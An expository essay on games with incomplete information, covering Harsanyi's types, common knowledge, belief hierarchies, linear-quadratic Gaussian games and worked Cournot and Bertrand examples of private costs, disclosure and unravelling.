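# Private costs and private beliefs in games: what a counterparty should be assumed to know

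## What one player may know about another

The simplest models in game theory assume that every player knows what every other player wants. When players don't, as is often the case with competitors and negotiators, the game has incomplete information. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) gives the example of two firms that compete on price. Neither knows the other's costs or financial resources precisely, so neither can say what profit or loss the other would make from a given pair of price and output policies. Each firm has some idea of the other's costs, which it could express as probabilities, but doesn't know exactly how much the other has found out about its own costs.

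A firm setting its price has to guess its rival's costs, because those costs will affect the rival's price. The rival's price also depends on what the rival guesses about the firm's costs, so the firm has to guess that too, and then guess what the rival thinks the firm believes about the rival's costs, and so on. Harsanyi called these first-order, second-order and third-order expectations, and he blamed the endless regress for the slow progress of the theory of games with incomplete information up to 1967. He avoided the regress by combining a player's private costs and private beliefs into a single "type" and assuming that all players share one probability distribution over the types.

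Sometimes only one player lacks information. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Harsanyi describes a government that wants to deregulate a firm but does not know the firm's costs, which the firm's managers do know.

### Games, objectives and beliefs

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash 1951) defines a *game* as a set of players and, for each player, a set of strategies and a payoff function, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' strategies. A *strategy* is a plan of action. A firm's strategy may be a single price, a rule for choosing a price based on what it learns, or a lottery over several prices (a mixed strategy).

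A player's *objective function* is the quantity it maximises or minimises, which depends on everyone's actions. Nash's payoffs are objective functions to maximise. Engineers often prefer costs, which are payoffs with the sign reversed. A player's *belief* is its set of subjective probabilities for whatever it does not know, including the other players' objectives and beliefs. Harsanyi assumed that every player has such a belief and maximises its expected payoff under it.

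A *best response* is a strategy that serves a player's objective at least as well as any other, given what the player expects the others to do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose their strategies at random. A strategy is *dominant* if it is the best one whatever the others do.

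According to UC San Diego's lecture notes *games and information*, a player who does not know another's utility cannot form expectations about that player's best strategy, and so cannot determine its own. This is a little too strong, because a player with a dominant strategy does not need to predict what others will do, and a player with a rough idea of the other's utility can still act on what the other is likely to do. But players who do need a forecast would naturally start with the other side's objective.

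### Incomplete and imperfect information

Harsanyi warned against confusing incomplete information with imperfect information. Information is *incomplete* when players do not know the rules of the game, including each other's objectives. It is *imperfect* when they do not know what moves other players, or chance, have already made. Poker has imperfect information because players cannot see each other's hands, but everyone knows the rules and the aim of winning chips. If two firms take turns posting prices publicly but keep their costs secret, information is incomplete because each firm sees every price but does not know how much the other profits from the prices it sets.

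Harsanyi listed three main ways in which information can be incomplete. Players may not know what physical outcome a combination of strategies will produce, how much some player values an outcome, or which strategies a player has available. He then reduced all three to ignorance about payoff functions. Only the reduction for available strategies needs an argument. If an army may or may not own a certain number of guns, one can treat firing that many guns as a strategy it certainly has, but whose payoff may be so low that the army would never choose it. For the analysis, a strategy that a player would never use is equivalent to one it does not have. A theory of private objectives therefore covers uncertainty about outcomes and available strategies as well as private tastes.

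Two firms may each know that the other prefers more money to less but not know how much risk the other would accept for a larger profit. Harsanyi pointed out that this is enough to make their information incomplete.

### Mutual and common knowledge

Harsanyi described players with incomplete information as those who "lack full information" about the rules. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, uses a stricter test, under which information is incomplete whenever the rules or the players' preferences are not *common knowledge*. By this test, a game can have incomplete information even if every player knows every cost.

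A fact is *mutual knowledge* if everyone knows it. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines a fact as *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student has learned privately that the teacher will be late. This is mutual knowledge, but each student may think that she alone knows. Once one of them mentions it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

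Suppose a rival obtains a firm's accounts without the firm noticing. Both now know the firm's costs, but the firm still sets prices as if they were secret, and the rival can count on that. If the firm then publishes the accounts, the rival learns nothing new about the costs, but it learns that the firm no longer thinks they are secret. The rival may change its own price for that reason alone.

A puzzle in the encyclopedia's article shows how an announcement can matter even when it repeats what everyone knows. Several people at a barbecue can see each other's faces but not their own, and two of them have sauce on their faces. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and says he will ring a bell until every messy diner has wiped his face. Both messy diners already knew that at least one face was messy, since each can see the other. But each thought his own face might be clean, in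 which case the other would see only clean faces. After the announcement, a diner who saw only clean faces would wipe his own at the first ring. Neither messy diner does, so each concludes that the other sees a messy face, which can only be his own, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

### Four questions about a counterparty

Call the other player, whose knowledge is at issue, the *counterparty*. What it knows about a player comes down to four questions:

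1. Does the counterparty know the player's objective function?
2. Does it know the player's belief?
3. Does it know the player's action?
4. Does the player know what the counterparty knows?

A player may know some of another player's preferences, actions and beliefs without knowing all of them. A poker player knows what her opponent wants and sees every bet he makes, but she does not know his belief about her hand, because that belief depends partly on cards she cannot see. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction for a painting may know neither what it is worth to his rivals nor what they have bid.

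Many models assume that the counterparty knows the objective. *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (2026), which studies games where players steer a system over time, makes an assumption of this kind and calls it standard in its field. It acknowledges that real players may be unsure of each other's penalty parameters, the numbers that set how heavily each kind of error counts against them. Without the assumption, a player would have to track a separate hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs for every value the unknown parameters might take, while also updating the probabilities of those values. The paper adds that such problems have no general closed-form solution even with a single player.

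A counterparty who knows a player's objective may still not know the player's beliefs. Battigalli models the counterparty as uncertain about both the player's private payoff parameter and the player's probabilities concerning the counterparty. Some models assume away the uncertainty about the player's probabilities. *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games* (2024) considers an opponent who knows a player's belief and acts on the same one. Both can then compute that belief step by step as the game proceeds, which keeps the calculation tractable. But the paper calls the assumption unrealistic, because players with different private information will hold different beliefs.

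The paper describes two exceptions. A better-informed player may be able to reconstruct the other's belief, and in some games the public observations are enough for each player to reconstruct the other's. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the counterparty knows a player's belief when the counterparty has seen the evidence behind it and knows how the player interprets that evidence. Without a justification like this, the assumption is only a convenience.

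The counterparty may see the player's action before choosing its own. If both move at the same time, the counterparty needs a *conjecture*, a belief about what the player will do. The obvious way to form one is to derive it from the player's objective and belief.

A player can know every objective in a game without knowing what the counterparty knows. Lecture notes from Ohio State University describe an auction in which each bidder knows what the object is worth to all the others, but doesn't know whether the others also know everyone's valuations or only their own. A bidder's best bid may well depend on which is true.

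### A matching game

A game with two actions on each side is enough to show why an objective alone does not predict behaviour. Player 2 has a private type, L or R. Type L does best by playing L and type R does best by playing R, whatever player 1 does, so each type has a dominant action. Player 1 chooses U or D at the same moment, with these payoffs:

| Player 1's payoff | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
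|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays U | 3 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays D | 0 | 1 |

If player 1 knows the type, it plays U against L for a payoff of 3 and D against R for a payoff of 1. If it does not know the type and assigns probability p to L, its expected payoff is 3p from U and 1 − p from D. U is therefore at least as good as D when 3p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/4.

Suppose two people who could fill the role of player 1 have the same payoffs, but one puts p at 0.2 and the other at 0.3. The first expects 0.6 from U and 0.8 from D, and plays D. The second expects 0.9 from U and 0.7 from D, and plays U. An observer who knew player 1's payoffs exactly, but nothing about its belief about p, could not predict which of the two it would play.

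The payoffs also determine how much player 1 loses by not knowing the type. Player 1 would expect 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, if it knew the type, but expects only the larger of 3p and 1 − p without that knowledge. The difference is 1 − p when p is above 1/4 and 3p when p is below 1/4. It is largest when p is exactly 1/4, where it equals 0.75.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games with Incomplete Information* gives a more familiar example with much the same structure. A firm is deciding whether to hire a worker, who will work if his ability is high and shirk if it is low. The firm gains 1 if he works, loses 1 if he shirks, and gets 0 if it hires nobody. It should hire if it thinks high ability is at least as likely as low. If the probability of high ability is 3/4, the firm's expected gain from hiring is 1/2. The chapter stresses that the firm knows that the worker knows his own ability, so even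 this example involves knowledge about another player's knowledge.

### When the informed player needs the other's belief

Player 2 in the matching game can ignore player 1's belief, because its own best action never depends on what player 1 does. In an example of Battigalli's, a player does need to consider the other's belief. One player knows which of two states the world is in, and the other assigns probability p to state one. The informed player chooses a or b, and the uninformed player chooses x or y (relabeled here to avoid confusion with L and R). Each cell lists the informed player's payoff first.

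| | Uninformed plays x | Uninformed plays y |
|---|---|---|
| State one, informed plays a | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |
| State one, informed plays b | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| State two, informed plays a | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| State two, informed plays b | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

In state one, the informed player does better with a than with b whichever action the uninformed player takes, so it will play a. The uninformed player can work this out. If it assigns probability p to state one, it therefore expects 1 − p from x, which gives it a payoff only in state two, and p from y, which gives it a payoff only in state one. It plays x if p is below 1/2 and y if p is above 1/2. In state two, the informed player does best by playing a against x and b against y, so it needs to know p to choose well, even though it knows the state and all the payoffs.

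Suppose p is 0.4, but the informed player thinks it is 0.6. In state two the uninformed player chooses x. The informed player expects y, so it plays b and gets 0, when a would have given it 1. The better-informed player has made a mistake about a belief. To avoid such mistakes, it needs to know more than the right value of p. It also has to know that the uninformed player knows that a is dominant in state one, since otherwise the choice between x and y might not depend on whether p is above or below 1/2.

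### What the modeller's choice decides

Anyone who models a game has to answer the four questions, if only by default, and the answers determine which equilibrium the model yields. In the matching game with complete information, player 1 plays U against type L and D against type R. If player 1 does not know the type and p is 0.2, it plays D against both. A modeler can also leave beliefs out, but Battigalli notes that a model with uncertain payoffs and no beliefs does not support ordinary equilibrium analysis. It supports weaker methods, which rule out actions that no belief could justify. In the matching game, these methods rule out neither U nor D for player 1.

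What a modeller assumes each player knows also determines whose mistakes the model can include. Under complete information player 1 never ends up with 0, so a modeller who sees real players miss a match has to call them irrational or change the model. If the model includes p, a rational player 1 can miss. In Battigalli's game, assuming that the informed player knows p rules out the error that lost that player a payoff of 1. Harsanyi devoted a section of his second part to exploiting an opponent's erroneous beliefs, which a model can describe only if it allows one player to be wrong and the other to know it.

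The harm done by assuming that payoffs are common knowledge depends on the game. Manea's *Bayesian Games* considers the strategies that survive when players are rational and their rationality is common knowledge. If a player in a game of complete information has only one such strategy, the prediction withstands small doubts about who knows what, but if the player has several, every one of them is sensitive to the assumption.

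## Types: putting private costs and private beliefs into one model

In Battigalli's game, the informed player could not choose well in state two without knowing p, the other player's probability for state one. A player who doesn't know p needs a belief about it, and in many games the other player will then care what that belief is. Harsanyi expressed this regress in probabilities. A firm's first-order expectation is a probability distribution over the payoff functions its rival might have, and each higher-order expectation is a distribution over the rival's possible expectations one order lower.

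This gets worse with more players. With n players, each needs n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones, or 4 and 16 with five players. Aumann had found a rigorous way to define distributions over distributions, but Harsanyi thought any model built on them would be too cumbersome to use.

### Building a type

Harsanyi first reduced all ignorance to ignorance about payoff functions. He then split each payoff function into a formula that every player knows and a list of parameters that at least one player does not. For example, two competing firms might both know that profit equals sales times the difference between price and unit cost, while only one of them knows the unit cost. The vector a_i contains the parameters that player i knows and some other player does not. Some of these may concern other players' payoffs. For example, a firm that has surveyed customers knows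 something about its rival's profits as well as its own. Parameters that nobody knows, such as next year's demand, drop out of the model because each player averages over them using its own probabilities.

The model treats beliefs the same way. Player i's probabilities for whatever it does not know follow a formula R_i that every player knows, but some or all of the other players do not know the formula's parameters, b_i. For a firm, b_i might record what it has learned about its rival's costs. The combined vector c_i = (a_i, b_i) is player i's *type*, which Battigalli describes as fixing the player's "tastes and thoughts".

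Let c_i be player i's type, c the list of all players' types, and c^i the same list without player i's. Player i's payoff is V_i(s_1, …, s_n; c), where s_1 to s_n are the players' strategies, and its belief about the other players' types is R_i(c^i | c_i). Firm 2's type includes its costs and its beliefs, so firm 1 needs only one probability distribution, over firm 2's types, instead of an infinite sequence of distributions.

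### Replacing ignorance with a lottery

Harsanyi then replaced the original game with one that starts with a lottery. Chance draws the whole list c from a probability distribution R*, and each player sees only its own c_i before choosing a strategy. With two firms, chance makes four draws. Two determine the firms' costs and finances, and two determine how much each firm finds out about the other. Each firm sees only the two draws that concern itself. All the players know the rules of this new game, including R*, so its information is complete. Its information is also imperfect, because no player sees all the draws, but game theorists already knew how to analyse games with imperfect information.

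Nobody has to believe the lottery really took place, and Battigalli calls it a metaphor. In one of Harsanyi's interpretations, chance picks each firm from a population of possible firms with different costs and different information. R* is then what an outside observer would believe if they had all the information the players share but none of their private information.

The new game can stand in for the old one only if every player has the same probabilities in both. This is the *consistency condition*:

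R_i(c^i | c_i) = R*(c^i | c_i)

The left side is the belief that a player of type c_i holds about the others. The right side is the belief it would hold if it started from R* and then learned its own type, calculated by dividing the probability of the whole list c by the total probability of c_i. If the condition holds, and the strategies, possible types and payoff functions are also the same, Harsanyi calls the two games *Bayes-equivalent*. He postulates that a player will follow the same decision rule in both, because a Bayesian player treats its own subjective probability of 0.3 as it would treat a known frequency of 0.3 in a lottery.

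Some sets of beliefs are inconsistent. If firm 1 thinks the two firms' costs are independent and firm 2 thinks they tend to be low together, no R* can produce both beliefs. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, worked out the case of two players with two types each. To be consistent, the players' four conditional probabilities must satisfy an equation that arbitrarily chosen numbers generally fail. There is disagreement about whether we have any reason to expect real players' beliefs to satisfy it.

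### An example with a private belief

Suppose that the uninformed player in Battigalli's game has seen some weak evidence about the state, and that this has left it with a p of either 0.4 or 0.6. The informed player doesn't know which. The following R* describes the situation:

| | Uninformed player has p = 0.4 | Uninformed player has p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| State one | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| State two | 0.3 | 0.2 |

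The uninformed player's two types have the same payoffs and differ only in their beliefs. The table satisfies the consistency condition. The left column sums to 0.5, and state one accounts for 0.2 of that, so a player who learns that it is in the left column should give state one a probability of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The informed player conditions on a row, so the probability it gives to p being 0.4 is 0.4 in state one and 0.6 in state two.

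The higher-order beliefs follow from the same four numbers. An uninformed player with p = 0.4 thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the state is one. If it is, the informed player believes with probability 0.4 that the uninformed player has p = 0.4. The uninformed player thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the state is two, and in that state the informed player believes the same thing with probability 0.6. The same method gives the informed player's beliefs about that belief, and so on to any level.

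### Bayesian Nash equilibrium

A strategy in the lottery game is a rule s_i(c_i) that assigns an action to every type player i might turn out to be. The rules form a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if each type's action is a best response given that type's belief and the other players' rules. For two players, i and j, with finitely many types, this means that for every type c_i the action s_i(c_i) is the s that maximises

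Σ R_i(c_j | c_i) · V_i(s, s_j(c_j); c_i, c_j)

where the sum runs over all of player j's types. Each term multiplies the probability that player j is a certain type by the payoff player i would get against that type's action. Player i's own type appears in the formula both through its payoff and through its belief, so changing either one can change what it does.

In the example, as before, the informed player plays a in state one, and the uninformed player plays x if its p is 0.4 and y if its p is 0.6. In state two, the informed player gets 1 from a if the other plays x, 2 from b if the other plays y, and 0 otherwise. It thinks the other will play x with probability 0.6, so it expects 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from a and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from b, and it plays b. If it had assumed the likelier value of p, it would have played a, which has the lower expected payoff given its actual beliefs.

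A player could also choose its whole rule before learning its type, to maximise its average payoff over all the types it might be. Harsanyi proved that this leads to the same choices, except perhaps for types with zero probability. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game with the lottery.

The economist Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi a different version, in which every type is a separate player. The example would then have four players, an informed one for each state and an uninformed one for each value of p. All four choose an action, and then a lottery selects one informed and one uninformed player to receive payoffs, while the other two get nothing. In general, if player i has k_i types, Selten's game has k_1 + … + k_n players. A 0.5 chance of selection halves a type's expected payoff from every action, so it doesn't affect which action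 is best.

Selten's version adds fictitious players, but it avoids an awkward feature of Harsanyi's lottery game, where a firm seems to exist briefly before it learns its own costs. It also works when the players' beliefs are inconsistent. As Mertens and Zamir describe it, each type can choose its opponents using its own probabilities, so R* is unnecessary.

### From belief hierarchies to types

Harsanyi replaced the infinite hierarchies of beliefs with types, but this left open whether a type could represent every hierarchy a player might have. Mertens and Zamir answered this by building types out of the hierarchies themselves. They start with a set S of possible parameters, such as all the combinations of costs that two firms could have. A player's first-level belief is a probability distribution over S. Its second-level belief is a joint distribution over S and all the players' first-level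 beliefs, and so on.

They require these levels to be *coherent*, which involves two conditions. Each level has to agree with the one below it wherever they cover the same thing, so a firm cannot give its rival a 0.3 chance of low costs at the first level and 0.4 at the second. Each player must also be certain of its own lower-level beliefs. Mertens and Zamir's main theorem then concerns the set T of all such infinite hierarchies for one player. It shows that

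T = the set of all probability distributions on S × T^(n−1)

where the equals sign means that the two sets match point for point, in a way that preserves which points are close together. A type therefore amounts to a joint belief about the parameters and the types of the other n − 1 players. As a definition of a type this would be circular, but the theorem proves that a set with this property exists. It also proves that every type model without redundant types sits somewhere inside this *universal* model.

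The theorem assumes that S is compact (roughly, closed and bounded). Mertens and Zamir argue that this isn't a serious restriction, because one can enlarge the set of parameters if necessary and rescale bounded utilities to lie between 0 and 1.

Players in the universal model may be unsure of their own payoffs as well as those of others. A model of private costs normally assumes that each firm knows its own costs and that everyone knows this. To get such a model, Mertens and Zamir keep only the first-level beliefs that agree with what each player knows about itself, and then build the higher levels from those. It is then common knowledge that each player knows its own utility function, although the function itself is not common knowledge.

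### What the players still have to share

Harsanyi's model doesn't assume common knowledge of what each player wants and believes, but it does assume common knowledge of how those things might vary. The players in his lottery game all know the formulas V_i and R_i, the list of possible types and the distribution R*. In the example, the informed player doesn't know p, but everyone knows that p is either 0.4 or 0.6 and that the four probabilities in the table are correct.

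Harsanyi built the model from the point of view of one player, j, and wrote that the formulas are known to all "in player j's opinion". His postulate of Bayes-equivalence likewise covers only player j's choices, because another player might use different formulas. Battigalli states the more usual assumption, that the whole Bayesian game is commonly known, or at least true and commonly believed, and adds that this assumption is informal. *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model* (2021) points out that nothing inside such a model settles whether the players know the model, and proposes a formal test. By this test, players are commonly certain of a model if it is common belief which events each player believes in each state.

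In his talk *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously: The Misunderstanding of John Harsanyi* (2018), the economist Stephen Morris uses "incomplete information" only for situations with no common knowledge assumptions at all. He uses "complete but imperfect information" for situations where people have private information but the structure of their environment is common knowledge.

The standard reply is that assuming a shared part loses no generality, because anything a player might doubt can go into the types. If firm 1 isn't sure that firm 2 knows the formula R_1, the modeller can add types of firm 2 that hold other views about firm 1's beliefs. Mertens and Zamir's theorem shows that this process ends, so it doesn't restart the regress. A type in the universal model is just its beliefs, so the formula R_i only restates the belief that defines the type. A player can no more doubt the formula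 than doubt that a firm with a unit cost of 3 has a unit cost of 3. The players still share the set S and the assumption that everyone has coherent probabilities, but little else.

This reply seems right about what a modeller could write down in principle, but hardly anyone works with the universal model, which is enormous even if S has only two elements. Battigalli calls a Bayesian game "simple" if a player's type consists only of its private information about payoffs, so that its beliefs follow from that information. Such a model could not include two types with the same private information but different beliefs, like the two people who might have filled the role of player 1 in the matching game with p at 0.2 and 0.3. He notes that economic models often leave it unclear whether their types represent anything beyond private information.

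Independent costs are an extreme case. If a model draws two firms' costs independently from a known distribution, a firm's own cost gives it no evidence about its rival's, so every type of the firm has the same belief, and the rival can work out what it is. Such a model has private costs but no private beliefs. Anyone who uses it assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that the counterparty knows the player's belief.

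Mertens and Zamir prove that a model with finitely many types can approximate any model as closely as one likes, which gives some justification for using small models. However, at any given degree of precision, their measure of closeness depends on only finitely many levels of belief. Two models can therefore be close by this measure but differ at higher levels, and Manea's point about sensitivity to small doubts suggests that such differences will sometimes affect what players do.

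The argument from the universal model also assumes that players have beliefs at every level. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* studies players whose reasoning is bounded and finds that, for them, no single type space contains all the others. To learn how such players behave across all strategic situations, an analyst would have to consider every type space.

### When beliefs about beliefs stop at the second step

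In some games the regress needs no special treatment. Engineers often use *linear-quadratic Gaussian* games, in which a changing quantity called the state responds linearly to the players' actions, costs are quadratic, and all random errors are normally distributed. *Linear-quadratic Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Hambly, Xu and Yang, 2023) studies two players, P and E, who take noisy private measurements of the state and see each other's past actions. Each player's action depends on its own estimate of the state, so P wants to estimate E's estimate, E wants to estimate P's estimate of that, and so on.

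At the start, P's estimate equals the true state plus an error e_P, and E's equals the true state plus an independent error e_E. Subtracting one from the other gives

E's estimate = P's estimate + e_E − e_P

P knows its own estimate, and both players know the variances of the errors. P therefore believes that E's estimate is normally distributed around P's own, with a variance equal to the sum of the two error variances. E can work out this distribution except for its mean, which is P's estimate, and E already has a belief about that estimate, so a third step would introduce no new unknown. Hambly and colleagues prove that the same holds in later rounds if both players use linear strategies, although the variance formula is more complicated because the players' errors are then correlated.

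The players also learn from each other's actions. If the state is a single number and E's action is its estimate times a known nonzero constant, P can divide by that constant to recover the estimate exactly. Once both players have done this, they share the same improved estimate of the previous round's state. If E's action has fewer dimensions than the state, P recovers only part of E's estimate.

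A player's best guess of the other's estimate can differ from its own estimate. *Linear Equilibria for Dynamic LQG Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2019) analyses players who share a prior belief about a fixed state. Suppose this prior has mean 0 and variance 4, and players A and B each see the state with an independent error of variance 1. Each then estimates the state as 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 times its signal. If A sees 5, it estimates the state at 4. A expects B's signal to be 4 on average, so it expects B's estimate to be 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and B's guess of A's estimate to be 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.56. These guesses about guesses continue forever, but each is a known multiple of the player's own estimate, so that estimate is the only private number a player has to track. Once the players have acted, the multiples change and a constant may be added, but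 everyone can calculate both from public information.

Normal distributions make the calculation easy, but the result doesn't depend on them. *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2020) shows that it is enough for the players' signals to be independent of each other given the state and past actions. All the players can then calculate how likely player j is to hold each possible belief, given each value of the state. To predict player j's belief, player i averages these probabilities over the possible states, weighting each state by how likely it thinks that state is. Player i's signals improve this prediction only through what they reveal about the state, so the others don't need to guess anything about the prediction beyond player i's belief about the state.

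None of this applies directly to private costs, because the players in Hambly and colleagues' model know all its parameters, including each other's costs, and have private information only about the state. P can interpret E's action because it knows the multiple that turns E's estimate into an action, which depends on E's costs. If those costs were private, a large action could mean either a high estimate or a low cost of acting, and P would need a joint belief about both.

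Whether players can see each other's actions also matters. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) studies two players with opposed objectives who cannot. The cost parameters are again common knowledge, but the regress of beliefs about beliefs returns. Guan and colleagues cut it off by assuming that each player takes its own estimate of the state as its best guess of the other's estimate, and reasons no further. Hambly and colleagues derived the same equality as a result. Guan and colleagues call it their most restrictive assumption, and defend it partly with numerical evidence from similar games, where low-order beliefs approximated higher-order ones with bounded error.

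## When a private cost changes the equilibrium, and when it does not

A private cost changes the outcome of some games but not others. It changes the outcome in a simple market with two sellers, where one can work out the equilibrium by hand whether the cost is private or known to both sellers.

### A duopoly with one private cost

Two firms in *Cournot* competition make the same product and choose their outputs at the same time. If total output is Q, the price is 12 − Q. Firm 1 has a unit cost of 3, and both firms know it. Firm 2's unit cost, c, is 0 or 6 with equal probability. Only firm 2 knows which, but both firms know the probabilities.

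Firm 1's profit is (12 − q1 − q2 − 3) × q1, where q1 and q2 are the two outputs. The best outputs are therefore

q1 = (9 − q2)/2 for firm 1

q2 = (12 − c − q1)/2 for firm 2

so each firm wants to produce less if it expects the other to produce more.

If firm 1 observes c, the two equations give outputs of 2 for firm 1 and 5 for firm 2 when c is 0, and 4 and 1 when c is 6. If firm 1 doesn't observe c, it has to choose a single output. Only firm 2's average output matters to this choice, because firm 1's profit is linear in firm 2's output. Substituting that average, (9 − q1)/2, for q2 in firm 1's equation gives q1 = 3. In the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, firm 1 therefore makes 3, and firm 2 makes 4.5 if its cost is 0 and 1.5 if its cost is 6.

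| | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 observes c = 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 25 |
| Firm 1 observes c = 6 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| c = 0 is private | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| c = 6 is private | 3 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 2.25 |

Firm 1 earns 10 on average if it observes the cost and 9 if it doesn't. Firm 2, which always knows the cost, earns 13 on average if firm 1 also observes it and 11.25 if firm 1 doesn't, so both firms earn less when the cost is private.

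Firm 2's profit in the table is always the square of its output. Its output averages 3 whether or not firm 1 knows firm 2's cost, so its average profit is 9 plus the variance of its output. The variance is 2.25 if firm 1 doesn't know the cost and 4 if it does, because an informed firm 1 produces less when firm 2's cost is low and more when it is high. *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) uses the same argument for linear markets in general.

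A modeller who replaces firm 2's private cost with its average, 3, gets firm 1's output right but understates firm 2's profit. In that model, both firms produce 3 and firm 2 earns 9, but firm 2's actual average profit is 11.25.

Buyers are slightly better off when the cost is private. Their surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, averages 19.125, compared with 18.5 when firm 1 observes the cost. The firms gain more than the buyers lose when firm 1 observes it. Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, found the same pattern for Cournot competition with linear demand. Sharing cost information shifts production to lower-cost firms, which raises expected profits and total welfare, but it also makes total output vary less, which lowers expected consumer surplus.

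Suppose firm 1 learns c without firm 2 noticing. Firm 2 still produces 4.5 or 1.5, and firm 1 responds with 2.25 or 3.75. Firm 1's average profit is then about 9.56 and firm 2's about 12.38, so firm 2 gains on average from being spied on. If firm 2 learns of the spying and adjusts its output, the averages rise further, to 10 and 13.

Palafox, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Smooth Information Gathering in Two-Player Noncooperative Games*, study a player who can spend limited resources on learning the other's costs. They assume that the other player sees both how those resources are spent and what they reveal, and describe this as a worst case. It may be the worst case in their application, where one player defends a tower that the other can attack from three directions, but in the duopoly firm 1 does better under this assumption.

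### Disclosure and silence

Before firm 2 learns its cost, it would like to commit to reveal its cost to firm 1, because this raises its average profit by 1.75. Once it knows its cost, it wants firm 1 to know it only if the cost is low. Revealing a low cost raises firm 2's profit by 4.75, while revealing a high cost lowers it by 1.25.

If firm 1 believes that firm 2's cost is low with probability p, and firm 2 knows this, firm 1 produces 4 − 2p. Firm 2 then produces 4 + p if its cost is low and 1 + p if its cost is high. Both types of firm 2 therefore want firm 1 to think that the cost is low.

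Suppose firm 2 can prove its cost for free but cannot forge the proof. The low-cost type will prove its cost is low, to earn 25 instead of at most 20.25. Firm 1 then infers from silence that the cost is high, and produces 4. The high-cost type therefore can't keep its cost secret, even though disclosure is voluntary, and it earns 1 whether it discloses or not.

With more types, this *unravelling* happens in stages. Let firm 2's cost be 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal probability. If nobody disclosed, firm 1 would treat a silent firm as having an average cost of 3, so types 0 and 2 would rather prove their costs. The average cost of the silent types is then 5, so type 4 also prefers to prove its cost, and only type 6 stays silent. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) gives general conditions under which players who can make certifiable statements before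 a game reveal everything.

Unravelling can stop early if firm 1 isn't sure that firm 2 can prove its cost. With two possible costs and a probability of one half that firm 2 has proof, silence might come from a low-cost firm without proof. Firm 1 then believes a silent firm has low costs with probability one third. A silent high-cost firm earns about 1.78, more than the 1 it would earn if firm 1 knew its cost but less than the 2.25 it would earn if disclosure were impossible. Darrough obtains a similar result when rivals are unsure whether a firm has received any private information.

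A firm may also be unable to prove its cost. Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, note that a firm's cost function is part of its internal accounts, which outsiders do not audit. If firm 2 can only announce its cost, it will claim a low cost even when its cost is high. If firm 1 believed the false claim, it would produce 2, and firm 2 would produce 2 and earn 4 instead of 1. Firm 1 should therefore ignore the announcement. Goltsman and Pavlov prove that no fixed number of rounds of such talk conveys any information if firms always produce whatever their costs, their costs are independent, and each unit of a rival's output lowers a firm's price by the same amount.

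They also found a way around this when both firms have private costs. Each firm reports its cost to a mediator, who makes an announcement only if both report high costs. In their example, low-cost firms always produce at full capacity, so information about the other firm is of no use to them. A high-cost firm needs that information because its best output depends on what its rival makes. It can make its rival produce less by lying about its cost, but then it doesn't learn its rival's cost. If low costs are common enough and low-cost firms have enough capacity, a high-cost firm does better by reporting truthfully.

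### Competition in prices

The incentive to reveal costs reverses when firms set prices for somewhat different products, a form of *Bertrand* competition. Suppose the costs are the same as before, but each firm's sales equal 4 minus its own price plus its rival's price. Firm 1's best price is then (7 + p2)/2 and firm 2's is (4 + c + p1)/2, where p1 and p2 are the two firms' prices.

If firm 1 observes firm 2's cost c, firm 1 charges 6 and firm 2 charges 5 when c is 0, and they charge 8 and 9 when c is 6. Firm 2 earns 25 in the first case and 9 in the second, an average of 17. If the cost is private, firm 1 charges 7 in both cases, while firm 2 charges 5.5 when c is 0 and 8.5 when c is 6. Firm 2 then earns 30.25 or 6.25, an average of 18.25, so it would rather commit to keeping its cost secret. Firm 1 would rather know the cost, since it averages 17 with the information and 16 without it.

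When firm 1 knows that firm 2 has low costs, it lowers its price from 7 to 6, which hurts firm 2 just when firm 2 makes the most on each sale. In the Cournot market, firm 1 responded to firm 2's low costs by producing less, which helped firm 2.

Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, found that when two firms have unknown private costs, sharing information about those costs is a dominant strategy if the firms set quantities, and concealing it is dominant if they set prices. Shapiro's result covers only quantity competition. Darrough reproduces both of Gal-Or's results with linear demand and independent, normally distributed costs. In that model, price-setting firms would reject even a binding agreement for both to disclose their costs.

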